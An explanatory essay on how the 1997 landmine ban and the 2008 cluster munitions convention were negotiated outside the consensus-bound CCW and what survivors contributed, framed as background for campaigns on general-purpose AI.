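# The landmine and cluster munition bans: what visible victims did for the campaigns, and what carries over to general-purpose AI

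## What are the two bans, and what makes a campaign victim-centered?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 are agreements by most of the world's states to give up two kinds of explosive weapon. Coalitions of campaigning organisations, people injured by the weapons, and small and medium-sized states brought the treaties about without the United States, Russia and China, which still belong to neither. Armies had laid mines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War, but the 1997 treaty was the first comprehensive ban on a conventional weapon (one that is not nuclear, chemical or biological) in widespread use, as Williams (1999) points out in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. Jody Williams is not a neutral source, since she coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, but the Nobel Committee also called the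 campaign a possible model for later disarmament efforts. The Convention on Cluster Munitions was the first large attempt to repeat it, and the mine-clearance charity MAG describes the convention as inspired by the Mine Ban Treaty.

### The weapons, and why they outlast wars

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on it, catching a tripwire or coming close. Soldiers lay mines on the ground or just beneath the surface to keep an enemy off a road or field. Blast mines explode upward through the foot, driving soil and bits of shoe into the leg, and survivors often lose the limb. Fragmentation mines throw metal outward and can hit several people at once. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, calls mines "victim-activated". Most of the problems with mines arise because the victim sets them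 off, so no one decides at that moment whether the person is an enemy, and a mine can still explode after the war has ended.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters explosive submunitions, often dozens or hundreds, over a wide area. The submunitions are meant to explode on impact, but some do not because a fuze fails or the ground is soft. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty banning cluster munitions, identifies two dangers to civilians. The weapon saturates a whole area when an army uses it, and it leaves unexploded submunitions behind. According to *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions* (Hunt, 2020), clearance teams find these hanging in vegetation or lying on rooftops, and they are risky to handle because they have already failed to work as intended.

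A mine that kills a farmer twenty years after a ceasefire has worked as designed, while a submunition that does the same has malfunctioned. The difference doesn't matter to the farmer's family, but it mattered in diplomacy because governments that wanted to keep the weapons could offer technical remedies, such as mines that destroy themselves after a set time and submunitions that fail less often.

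The danger can grow after fighting stops. In Syria, civilians returned in large numbers after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and casualties from mines and other unexploded ordnance rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Worldwide, civilians made up some 84 per cent of the 6,929 casualties recorded that year. Children are at particular risk because they pick up explosive objects that they mistake for toys. Beyond the injuries, people cannot safely plough a field or walk to a school or a well if the ground may contain mines. At least 58 states and territories remain contaminated, as the UN human rights office reported in Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), and some of the mines and other ordnance still in the ground date from the two world wars.

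### What the treaties prohibit and require

States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty (or Ottawa Convention) in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa that December. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. Its members agree never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The ban covers mines that destroy or disable themselves, but not mines that only a vehicle will set off. Members may keep the minimum number of anti-personnel mines needed for training in detection and clearance.

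Members must also deal with existing mines. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, a state must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear its mined areas within ten. States "in a position to do so" must help survivors with medical care, rehabilitation and a return to social and economic life. Every member must report its progress once a year and make violations a crime in its own law.

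The mine ban treaty has 162 members. The latest is Lebanon, for which it entered into force on 1 November 2026 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon*). The treaty also had 162 members in 2017 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing*), but since then several states have joined and five European states have left. By 2017, the members included 34 of the 50 countries that had ever produced anti-personnel mines. The states still outside the treaty include permanent members of the UN Security Council and others with considerable stockpiles (DevelopmentAid, *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*).

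The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same structure. In May 2008, 107 states adopted it in Dublin. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A narrow exemption covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can single out one target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), and ten to clear contaminated land. Under both treaties, a state that cannot finish clearing in time may ask the other members for an extension.

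The later treaty, on cluster munitions, does more for victims. Its definition of a victim includes the dead and wounded and anyone who has suffered psychological injury, economic loss or social exclusion because of the weapons. It also includes their families and communities. The treaty requires each member to help the victims in its territory, whereas the mine treaty left this to states with the means. Hunt, who works for the campaign group Mines Action Canada, considers this requirement a new standard for disarmament treaties, and also the part of the convention that governments have carried out worst.

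In September 2026 the convention had 112 members and 12 signatories, according to the charity Humanity & Inclusion. A signatory has said it intends to join and should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but the detailed obligations bind it only once it ratifies. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, according to Mines Action Canada, six months after Lithuania became the first state to leave.

### Two rules of war and a forum that needs consensus

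The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, regulated landmines and cluster munitions before any treaty banned them. Two of its general rules matter here, and the International Court of Justice called them "cardinal principles" in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces must direct their attacks at combatants and military targets and never at civilians, so they may not use a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects soldiers. An army may kill or wound enemy fighters to put them out of action, but it may not use a weapon that causes more injury or pain than that requires. Governments applied this idea as early as 1868, when they renounced small exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration.

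Critics of mines could appeal to both rules. A mine under a footpath injures whoever sets it off, civilian or soldier. On suffering, a study of patients in ICRC hospitals on the Thai-Cambodian and Afghan-Pakistani borders showed that mine victims needed far more operations and blood transfusions than people wounded by most other weapons. States cited both rules in the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty, but in the preamble to the cluster munitions treaty they relied on distinction and the related duties to spare civilians.

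But neither rule settles the matter alone. An officer can reply that a fenced, marked and mapped minefield on a defended border endangers few civilians, so the fault lies with careless armies, not the weapon. The general rules leave that judgement to commanders and their lawyers, case by case. A ban removes it by forbidding members to lay the mines at all, even behind a good fence.

States were supposed to turn the general rules into rules for particular weapons through the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", which reflects the two general rules. The CCW is a framework to which states attach protocols, each on a type of weapon. Its protocol on mines restricted their use but did not ban them.

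The CCW's members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, which differs slightly from unanimity. A proposal passes if no state formally objects, so a government with doubts can let it through by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it however large the majority in favor. Negotiators who expect a veto also water down the draft to avoid it. The advantage of consensus is that the states with the largest arsenals stay in the negotiations, and any limit they accept there applies to the arsenals that matter most. Williams thought this advantage was not worth the concessions, and wrote that consensus would "inevitably" have gutted the mine treaty. Campaigners and like-minded states, the governments that already shared the goal, therefore negotiated both bans outside the CCW, in what became the Ottawa process and the Oslo process.

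### Campaigns built around victims

A victim-centered campaign bases its evidence, choice of spokespeople and demands on identifiable people who have already been harmed. "Victim" means anyone the weapon has killed, injured or otherwise harmed, including family members, and "survivor" means a living person it injured. In the mine campaign, the evidence came from organisations that encountered mines in their own work, including medical, refugee and development groups, and Williams attributes the campaign's credibility to that field experience. Survivors spoke to diplomats and the press. The demands included care for the injured and clearance of their land, as well as an end to the weapon. A campaign can instead argue from a forecast or a moral principle, for example, and many campaigns fall somewhere in between.

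Four organisations recur in the history of the two bans:

- The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with six organisations and grew by 1999 into a loose coalition of more than 1,200 in 80 countries.
- The Cluster Munition Coalition, which non-governmental organisations launched in 2003, did the same work on cluster munitions, and the two coalitions later merged as ICBL-CMC.
- The ICRC assists people caught up in armed conflicts and has a recognised role in developing the laws of war; it is neutral between warring parties, but it called publicly for a total ban on mines.
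- Human Rights Watch, which investigates and publicises abuses around the world, co-founded the landmine campaign after documenting, with Physicians for Human Rights, what mines had done in Cambodia.

The best-known explanation of why it might help a campaign to have victims at its centre comes from *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a book by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink about networks of activists who work across national borders. They studied campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women, as well as earlier ones such as the movement against slavery. They found that two kinds of issue came up most often where such networks had organised effectively.

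One kind of issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain shows who is responsible. Most cultures have some idea that the defenceless should not be hurt, so an appeal to it can work across borders with little adaptation. The short chain matters because a campaign needs to blame somebody who could have acted otherwise. When the cause of an injury is diffuse, or lies in the structure of an economy, the accused can always blame someone else. The other kind is legal inequality of opportunity, as when a state denies women the vote or, under apartheid, restricts by race where people may live and work. Because the wrong is written into law, the campaign can make a specific demand, the repeal of that law.

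Keck and Sikkink described this as a pattern in a modest number of campaigns. It does not imply that maimed victims are necessary or sufficient for a campaign to succeed. Landmines fit the first kind closely, since anyone can see how a buried mine causes the loss of a leg. Responsibility can be harder to trace, because decades after a war it may be impossible to tell who laid a particular mine. Campaigners could avoid this problem by blaming the weapon itself and the governments that kept making and stockpiling it.

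General-purpose AI is a much harder fit for a victim-centered campaign. The term covers AI models that people can use for a very wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents. One person may use a model to draft a contract and another may use it to search software for flaws, so its possible harms vary as widely as its uses. Some advocates of limits on this technology see the landmine campaign as a precedent. Sceptics say the comparison is misleading because many of the harms at issue have not yet happened, or reach people through a longer and more disputed chain of causes than a mine's harms do. The disagreement depends on which causes of the two bans' success needed visible victims, and which of those causes a campaign to limit general-purpose AI could reuse.

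## How did campaigners and governments get round the consensus forum?

Campaigners and sympathetic governments got round the consensus forum by leaving it and negotiating with whichever states would join them. They did this for landmines and then for cluster munitions, in much the same steps. After the members of the CCW failed to agree on a serious limit, one government invited others to write a treaty elsewhere by a fixed date. States endorsed the goal in a declaration before the hard bargaining began, a small group of governments kept control of the draft, and the final conference could decide by vote.

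| Step | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak result in the CCW | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| Invitation to negotiate elsewhere | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, November 2006 |
| Declaration of the goal | Brussels, June 1997 | Oslo, February 2007; Wellington, February 2008 |
| Final negotiation | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Signing | Ottawa, December 1997 (122 states) | Oslo, December 2008 (94 states) |

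Governments settled the final text of the mine treaty in Oslo, as the last stage of the Ottawa process, so the place names can be confusing.

### Two failures in Geneva

In the 1970s, thirteen states proposed a ban on anti-personnel weapons, including mines and cluster bombs, but the effort led only to the CCW. Rosy Cave tells this early history in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006) that compares the mine negotiations with later CCW talks. Campaigning organisations took up the idea of a ban again around 1990. Several began to coordinate in late 1991, and in October 1992 six of them launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The six were Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch, which investigated abuses; MAG, which cleared mines; and Medico International, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation.

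A treaty still looked remote, so the campaign first pressed governments to join the CCW's existing mine protocol and to stop exporting mines, according to Cave. In 1992 the United States became the first country to suspend exports, on the initiative of Senator Patrick Leahy and Congressman Lane Evans. Leahy also encouraged Handicap International in France to keep asking the French government for a conference to review the CCW, and France requested one in February 1993. Campaigners therefore helped to bring about the conference, and its failure later justified their leaving the CCW.

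Support for a total ban grew faster outside the conference than inside it. The ICRC endorsed a ban in February 1994, Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and Norway followed in June. CCW members met in Vienna that autumn but could not agree, and they finished in Geneva in May 1996 with an amended protocol. It banned anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. Mines scattered from a distance had to self-destruct, and long-lasting mines laid by other means had to be in marked and protected areas, unless enemy action made that impossible. States could delay some of these requirements for nine years. Borrie recounts that the ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate".

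Ten years later the same thing happened with cluster munitions. In 2003 the CCW's members had agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded ordnance after a war, but it did not restrict any weapon. Then, in July and August 2006, Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon, and the subject dominated the CCW's review conference that November. Sweden presented a declaration in which 25 states, less than a quarter of the membership, asked for an agreement to prohibit those cluster munitions that posed serious humanitarian hazards. Britain had worked out a rival proposal with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, under which experts would spend another year discussing how existing law applied. Any one member could block a stronger measure, so the conference agreed only to the discussions, and Mexico dissociated itself from the outcome.

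Norwegian diplomats had half expected this. They hoped to draw the 25 states into a separate negotiation once the conference had disappointed them, and they used the Swedish declaration as an initial list of states to invite. A weak result in the CCW therefore helped the governments that wanted to negotiate outside it. It showed which states were willing to join them, and it let them answer the charge that nobody had given the established forum a chance.

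### An invitation with a deadline

By May 1996 more than 40 states had said they wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but they had nowhere to negotiate one. The other obvious forum, the 61-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, also worked by consensus. A core group of eleven governments, including Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa, was already meeting campaigners alongside the Geneva talks. Robert Lawson, a Canadian official, suggested to his new foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, that Canada take the lead.

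In October 1996 Canada brought 50 supportive states to Ottawa, with 24 more as observers. On the last day Axworthy invited them all to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. He added that the campaign was "largely responsible for our being here today" and would now have to persuade other foreign ministers to come.

UN negotiators normally set an end date only when they are nearly finished. Axworthy's deadline discouraged delay, because a government that stalled or stayed away would find the text complete without it. It also gave national campaigns something definite to ask of their ministers. In late 2011, a speaker for Human Rights Watch remembered a rush of national, regional and international meetings that each ended with a list of tasks and the names of the people who would do them. Canada and its partners finished in about fourteen months. Kenneth Rutherford,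 a political scientist who had lost his legs to a mine, reckons in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000) that such negotiations usually take decades. He gives most of the credit for the speed to the campaigning organisations, though the deadline surely helped too.

Norway made its announcement on 17 November 2006, while the CCW conference was still in session. The American delegation said it was disappointed and called the move unhealthy for the CCW. The head of the British delegation, who had put his compromise together in under five days, felt that Norway had undercut him. But many of the same governments chose to attend Norway's own conference in February 2007. The Norwegians had hoped for about 30 states and got 49, including Japan and Poland, which had insisted on coming although both defended their stocks of the weapon. The new deadline for a treaty was the end of 2008.

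Setting a date in this way was risky. A senior diplomat from one of the more reluctant governments later told Borrie that the Oslo process had been "a hell of a gamble", and that the urgency of the problem probably justified it but it was not an example to follow.

### The declaration as the price of entry

In the CCW, even governments that opposed the purpose of a negotiation could veto its result. The organisers of the two bans instead asked states to accept the purpose first. States chose whether to take part on those terms, so the argument about whether to have a ban was largely over before the drafting conference opened.

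The Brussels Declaration of June 1997 committed 97 states to a comprehensive ban on the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of landmines, to destroying existing mines, and to helping affected countries with clearance. In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, an article on the later negotiations, Borrie (2008) writes that a state had to adhere to this declaration to take full part in the final conference on mines. In his book, he describes the United States negotiating there without having joined the declaration. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the organisers may have bent their rule so that the United States could take part.

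The first declaration on cluster munitions committed states to less. In Oslo, in February 2007, states promised to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for survivors' care and land clearance. The declaration didn't specify which munitions those were. Germany wanted a definition in the text, some governments wanted exemptions for their own models, and others wanted all cluster munitions banned. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian ambassador who led the work, kept the phrase open because any definition would have lost him signatures from one side or the other. British officials noticed that an earlier version had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, and that without "those" the sentence could cover all cluster munitions.

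The outcome stayed uncertain until the final morning, with delegates from NATO countries phoning their capitals from the corridors. Canada announced its support first, followed by Italy, Lebanon, Finland and Britain. Of the 49 governments, all but Japan, Poland and Romania joined. Japan still attended later meetings, partly because Japanese newspapers and broadcasters had taken up the subject.

Governments with doubts could attend and listen without committing themselves, as the 24 observers had done in Ottawa, and they could join later without having to reverse a public refusal. But by holding back, they lost the ability to stop the others.

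An open invitation also changed who was in the majority. European NATO members had gone to Oslo expecting to steer the process towards a ban that covered old and unreliable models but spared their newer ones. But at the next meeting, in Lima in May 2007, many of the 68 states present came from Latin America, Africa and Asia. They cared more about what the weapon did to civilians than about its military use. Serbia and the UN Development Programme held a conference in Belgrade that October for countries where cluster munitions had fallen, and 22 attended. By December, 138 states had registered for the meeting in Vienna. Some of the newcomers had never belonged to the CCW.

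### Control of the draft and the power to vote

Diplomats in a consensus forum usually negotiate on a "rolling text", putting square brackets around every disputed phrase. In early 2008 the CCW's experts produced a one-page working definition of a cluster munition with 40 brackets and more than 50 possible readings. In the Ottawa and Oslo processes, the sponsors wrote the drafts themselves. Austria was in charge of a ten-page text on mines. For cluster munitions, a core group of seven (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) revised the draft between meetings based on its own assessment of where opinion lay.

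That gave a few governments a good deal of power, and others tried to take some of it back in Wellington in February 2008. Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain pushed hard to get their amendments into the draft before the final negotiation in Dublin. Diplomats confusingly called this group the "like-minded", though most members were military allies of the United States and what they shared was unease about the process. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in the chair, refused to negotiate on the text before Dublin. Meanwhile, Ahmad Arafa, a Lebanese delegate, got hold of the campaigners' internal paper on each government's position and used it to assemble a counter-group, the "Friends of the Affected", which included Cambodia, Laos, Sierra Leone and Zambia.

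As a compromise, the organisers attached the allies' proposals to the draft as a compendium. Under the Wellington Declaration, both went to the Dublin conference, the draft as the "basic proposal" and the compendium as other proposals. Eighty-two states endorsed the declaration on the closing day in Wellington, and 111 had done so by the time the Dublin conference began.

The distinction mattered because of the voting rules. The core group adopted the rules of the 1997 mine conference for Dublin, with few changes. Delegates had to seek general agreement first, but if that failed they could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote. On one reading, changing the basic proposal required the same majority, so with 107 states voting, an amendment would have needed 72 votes and 36 states could have defeated it. The ban's supporters had far more votes than that, so they could have stopped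 others from weakening it, whereas in the CCW a single state could prevent a ban.

The United States had faced the same rules in Oslo in September 1997. It had spent the first part of that year trying to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, and decided to join the Oslo negotiation only two weeks before it opened. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia stayed away. The American delegation wanted exceptions for the minefields between North and South Korea and for devices attached to some of its anti-tank mines. These devices explode when a person disturbs the mine, so they act as anti-personnel mines. The conference gave the Americans an extra day, which senior politicians in Washington used to lobby other governments. A few states, including Australia and Japan, also wanted changes. On 18 September the delegation told the conference that it had too little support and withdrew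 its proposals, and the other states adopted the treaty.

Under consensus, the United States could have held out for its exceptions, leaving the other countries to choose between accepting them and having no treaty. In Oslo, the other countries could outvote it. The voting rule removed that leverage without anyone having to call a vote, and the same happened in the cluster munition negotiations eleven years later.

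The campaigners had been less confident than this suggests. The Human Rights Watch speaker recalled that he had privately feared small amendments would together ruin the text, and was surprised when the final treaty was stronger than the draft. He also credited the Nobel Peace Prize, announced three weeks later, with the rise from 89 states that adopted the treaty in Oslo to 122 that signed it in Ottawa. The prize gave campaigners access to ministers and heads of government, where previously they had met junior embassy staff. Still, 97 states had endorsed the goal in Brussels by June, so some of the increase must have come from governments that were in favor before the prize.

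At the Dublin conference of 19 to 30 May 2008, the president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, gave each difficult article to a colleague to work on in a side room. Delegates settled most of the treaty in the first week, including clearance and help for victims. The hardest questions were which weapons to count as cluster munitions and what members could do in joint operations with countries outside the treaty. On the second Tuesday, O'Ceallaigh took back control of the text. The next morning he issued a complete treaty and asked every delegation to find out whether its government could accept it unchanged.

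A package like this works only if nobody reopens it. Britain helped by announcing that day that it would support a ban on all the cluster munitions it had in service. Zambia then accepted the package for the African states, although they disliked parts of it, and warned that they would reconsider if anyone else asked for changes. O'Ceallaigh made one change, at Lebanon's request, so that the treaty "strongly" encouraged past users to help with clearance. Britain agreed within minutes, and he added the word as a correction. The 107 states adopted the treaty on 30 May, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

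### How the coalitions divided the work

Governments hosted and chaired the conferences, drafted the texts and provided most of the money. The ICRC and UN agencies backed the process, and their authority reassured states that worried about going outside the CCW. Campaigners brought evidence from the field and pressed governments at home.

The landmine campaign had no central office. A coordinator and a steering committee set the common demand, and national campaigns pursued it in ways that suited their own countries. Campaign members in a capital could sometimes reach officials there sooner than a sponsoring government's embassy could. Canada's government worked especially closely with its own campaigners, and Lemieux (2018), in *The Cascade of Global Norms*, attributes much of the treaty's success to the trust between them and to individuals who could move between government and the campaign.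 Lemieux interviewed only Canadians who had belonged to that partnership, so her study is better evidence of how its members experienced it than of what decided the outcome.

The Cluster Munition Coalition started smaller, with one full-time employee in the middle of 2006, and had to grow quickly. In early 2007 its member organisations appointed three co-chairs, from the British charity Landmine Action, Human Rights Watch and Norwegian People's Aid, and later that year they hired more staff. At the conferences, a "front bench" of specialists argued over technical points in the chair's consultations. Other campaigners each lobbied particular governments, a press team dealt with journalists, and Handicap International organised a group of survivors. The landmine campaign added cluster munitions to its mandate in December 2006 and brought in its national branches. A local organisation ran the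 public events for each conference, as Oxfam New Zealand did in Wellington.

Wellington also showed how such an arrangement could break down. While some campaigners reasoned with the American allies indoors, others stood outside with placards telling Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Denmark that they should be ashamed. Veterans of the landmine campaign complained that the coalition had become too friendly with governments. Canada's chief delegate, visibly hurt, told the campaigners that the states they were attacking would be among the treaty's firmest supporters. Borrie, who watched the quarrel, doubts that the placards achieved much beyond making people angrier. For Dublin, Simon Conway of Landmine Action, a former British army officer, drew up a plan that gave everyone a job.

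Two sets of talks in Dublin give a rough idea of how much campaigners' access mattered. MacKay ran the talks on the definition of a cluster munition as open meetings, in which campaigners and the ICRC could question each government's case for an exemption, and most of the exemptions fell. Switzerland's ambassador limited the talks on joint military operations to fewer than 20 delegations, and the campaigners lost on that article. Access was not the only difference, since US allies cared intensely about operating alongside American forces and might have prevailed even in open meetings. But some of them evidently thought access mattered, because after Wellington they asked Ireland to keep campaigners out of the informal talks.

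### The case against treaties without the great powers

The most obvious objection to making treaties this way is that it leaves out the states whose conduct matters most. The United States alone is thought to have held nearly a billion submunitions in 1994. During the Dublin conference, Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told journalists that governments would not solve the humanitarian problem unless all the major producers and users agreed on how to regulate the weapon. The mine negotiations give this argument some support. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all five later accepted the CCW's 1996 mine protocol. The protocol is weak, but it is the only treaty rule specific to mines that binds their armies.

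The great powers still influenced the negotiations from outside. The United States had no delegation at the Dublin conference, but it warned its allies that a ban could make joint operations unlawful. Mull even suggested that American warships carrying cluster munitions could no longer help after earthquakes and typhoons in member countries. Hardly anyone in Dublin took the claim about disaster relief seriously, but the warning about joint operations led the allies to insist on an article that lets members' forces take part in operations with countries that have not given up the weapon. Campaigners criticised the article sharply, and it became one of the most disputed in the treaty.

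Defenders of the two treaties reply that a strong agreement with the great powers was never on offer. After years of discussion, members of the CCW had produced a 1996 rule on landmines with exceptions and a 2006 decision to keep talking about cluster munitions. Defenders also argue that a clear ban makes a weapon disreputable, which puts pressure even on states that have not signed, whereas a rule permitting some models leads armies to regard those models as acceptable. The bans also bound some states that had used or stockpiled the weapons. Britain had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, and several other members had stocks that they would now have to destroy.

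Moving negotiations outside the CCW also changed what the states that stayed would accept. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo declaration, the United States said for the first time that it would support negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW. That November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal", which did not commit them to a treaty. Some observers suspected that the United States chiefly wanted to give its allies a respectable alternative to the Oslo process. Even if they were right, the United States would not have moved this far without a rival negotiation.

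The CCW's members were still negotiating on cluster munitions in November 2011, when they considered a draft protocol that the United States supported. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many later models under certain conditions. The forum worked by consensus, so the draft failed when some 50 states, most of them committed to the 2008 treaty, said they could not accept it. The states that blocked this weak rule included governments that had walked out in 2006 because a minority could prevent the forum from adopting a strong one.

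The defeat complicates the defenders' reply. In 1996 and 2006 they could fairly say that the large powers had refused anything worth having. In 2011, however, a limited rule that covered some American stocks was within reach. The treaty's supporters turned it down because they thought legal approval for the newer weapons would do more harm than removing the old ones would do good. They may have been right, but their choice left the largest holders free of any treaty limit written specifically for cluster munitions.

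A second objection concerns the campaigners. Cave reports that some governments did not want to repeat the open methods of the Ottawa process, because non-governmental organisations are not accountable in the way governments are and may lack competence in national security. In April 2008 Richard Kidd, a State Department official responsible for weapons removal, complained that campaigners had used money from one of the participating states to heckle delegations. He presumably meant Norway, which did pay for a post in the landmine campaign to work on cluster munitions and also funded Borrie's history of the negotiations.

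The campaigners had no vote, though. On the last afternoon of bargaining at the Dublin conference, they asked O'Ceallaigh to tighten the article on joint operations. Canada would not agree, and he turned them down, although he feared that the campaigners might then denounce the treaty. Governments also had to ratify the text at home before it bound them. As Cave says of both processes she studied, states accept only the treaties they are willing to carry out.

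This answers the charge that campaigners made the decisions, but not the concern about their influence, which came earlier and was less visible. They briefed small delegations that had no weapons experts of their own, and their slogan in Wellington, "no changes to the text", became in effect the position of several dozen governments. Whether that was improper depends partly on how it compares with the consensus rule, which let a single government overrule all the others without persuading anyone.

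### What the change of forum owed to victims

None of the procedural steps required victims, and governments could use an entry declaration, a deadline and a two-thirds rule to negotiate a tax treaty. The deaths and injuries were a reason to find another year of discussion in Geneva intolerable, and affected states supplied some of the votes. Afghanistan, Laos, Lebanon and Serbia had standing in the Oslo process because cluster munitions had fallen on their territory, and it was affected states like these that resisted the allies in Wellington. The campaigners had seats partly because of what their organisations had learned from treating and rehabilitating the wounded.

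But earlier casualties had not led governments to leave the CCW. Unexploded ordnance killed and injured civilians in Kosovo after 1999, and aid organisations and the ICRC published evidence of this, yet governments produced only the modest CCW protocol of 2003. Cave argues that this was because the campaigners were then only a loose group of organisations, with a complicated demand and little public pressure behind them. Writing before the Lebanon war, she found no government confident enough to accept the political consequences of leading on cluster munitions.

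Norway took that risk within the year, after the war in Lebanon. The people whom Borrie interviewed disagreed about whether the new casualties were decisive, and some called the war a necessary but not sufficient catalyst. The parties that formed the Norwegian government had already promised international action on cluster munitions in their coalition agreement of October 2005, nine months before the war began. Survivors had been almost entirely absent from the CCW's discussions of the weapon and had played no prominent part in founding the Cluster Munition Coalition. When a Serbian survivor spoke at the campaigners' forum in Oslo in February 2007, the invitations had already gone out and the delegates had arrived.

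## What did survivors do, and what did it change?

Survivors had little to do with the decision to leave the CCW, but they were prominent by the time governments signed the two treaties. Some were witnesses, who told diplomats and journalists what the weapons had done to them. Some were lobbyists, who asked particular governments for particular decisions. A few were also drafters, or at least made proposals that reached the drafters. The same person might fill all three roles in a week, but the roles are worth distinguishing because a speech can move diplomats deeply without changing their governments' instructions.

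### Survivors in the landmine campaign

Cambodian survivors joined the landmine campaign through a training centre called the Center of the Dove. The Jesuit Refugee Service (JRS), a Catholic organisation that had worked in the refugee camps on the Thai border, brought people from all four sides of the civil war to the centre to learn trades and then teach them. In the sculpture class, a teacher who had lost a leg to a mine told one of his students that the student had probably laid it.

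Four former soldiers at the centre wrote a letter saying they had laid mines that took one another's arms, legs and eyes. They begged the world to stop making and laying mines, to start clearing them, and to let disabled people live a full life again. In *Unorthodox and Historic*, Valcárcel Silvela (2024) quotes Denise Coghlan, the Australian nun who leads JRS in Cambodia, as saying that the Cambodian movement against mines began with this letter. The testimony was unusual because the writers had used mines themselves, so nobody could tell them they did not understand what mines were for.

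JRS joined the international campaign in 1994 and made it a rule that survivors would speak for themselves. One of the four letter-writers, Tun Channareth, asked the Pope to support a ban, and the Pope agreed. In December 1997, Channareth accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf, on stage in Oslo in his wheelchair. He was still lobbying in November 2022, when the treaty's members met in Geneva.

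Other survivors set up their own organisations. The best known was the Landmine Survivors Network, which two Americans founded in the mid-1990s: Jerry White, who had lost a leg to a mine as a student, and the political scientist Kenneth Rutherford. In August 1997, three weeks before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, they accompanied Diana, Princess of Wales, to Bosnia to meet survivors. They also pressed governments to include help for survivors in the treaty.

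The effect of the survivors' work is less clear. Valcárcel Silvela works for JRS and tells the story as its success. She describes clearly what the survivors did, but names no government that changed its position because of them. The treaty did gain a clause on victim assistance, which the Brussels Declaration had not listed among the essential elements. However, the clause did not define a victim or require anyone to draw up a plan.

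### The Ban Advocates

Ten years later, survivors of cluster munitions had an organised group from an early stage of the negotiations. Handicap International had spent two years researching the weapon's effects on people, and its staff thought the people affected should take part in the diplomacy. In September 2007 it held a first training meeting in Belgrade for people from affected communities in Afghanistan, Lebanon, Serbia and Tajikistan. Norway, Germany and the Cluster Munition Coalition supported the pilot project, even though Germany was seeking exemptions from the ban at the time.

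Stan Brabant, who ran the project for Handicap International, described the meeting a few weeks later in a post for Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog on disarmament diplomacy. The participants talked about blindness, poverty and the deaths of parents, and some asked why they alone in their families had survived. After a few days of training, ten of them became the first "Ban Advocates" and agreed to spend the next year explaining to diplomats, soldiers and journalists why the weapon should be banned and what their communities needed. The group included Sladjan Vučković, who had cleared unexploded submunitions in Serbia until one severely injured him, and his wife Dusica, who spoke for the families.

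Their first large audience was the conference of affected states in Belgrade that October. Brabant gives Vučković's testimony in a chapter of *Implementing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Vignard, Brabant and colleagues, 2010). In April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Vučković was clearing a road near the town of Kursumlija when he saw a blue car with its doors open and holes all over it. He had to check it for submunitions, and on the back seat he found a child's bag of toys in a lot of blood. Under the seat was a bottle with a little milk left in it. Someone had already taken away the family's bodies. He had seen no military target nearby.

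One delegate recalled, "We couldn't get too emotional, we couldn't just burst out crying." Vučković's factual way of telling the story made it harder to stay composed. Another advocate then spoke about practical ways to help victims, which gave the diplomats time to recover. Whether or not anyone had planned it, the order worked well because the delegates heard a reason to act and then what they could do.

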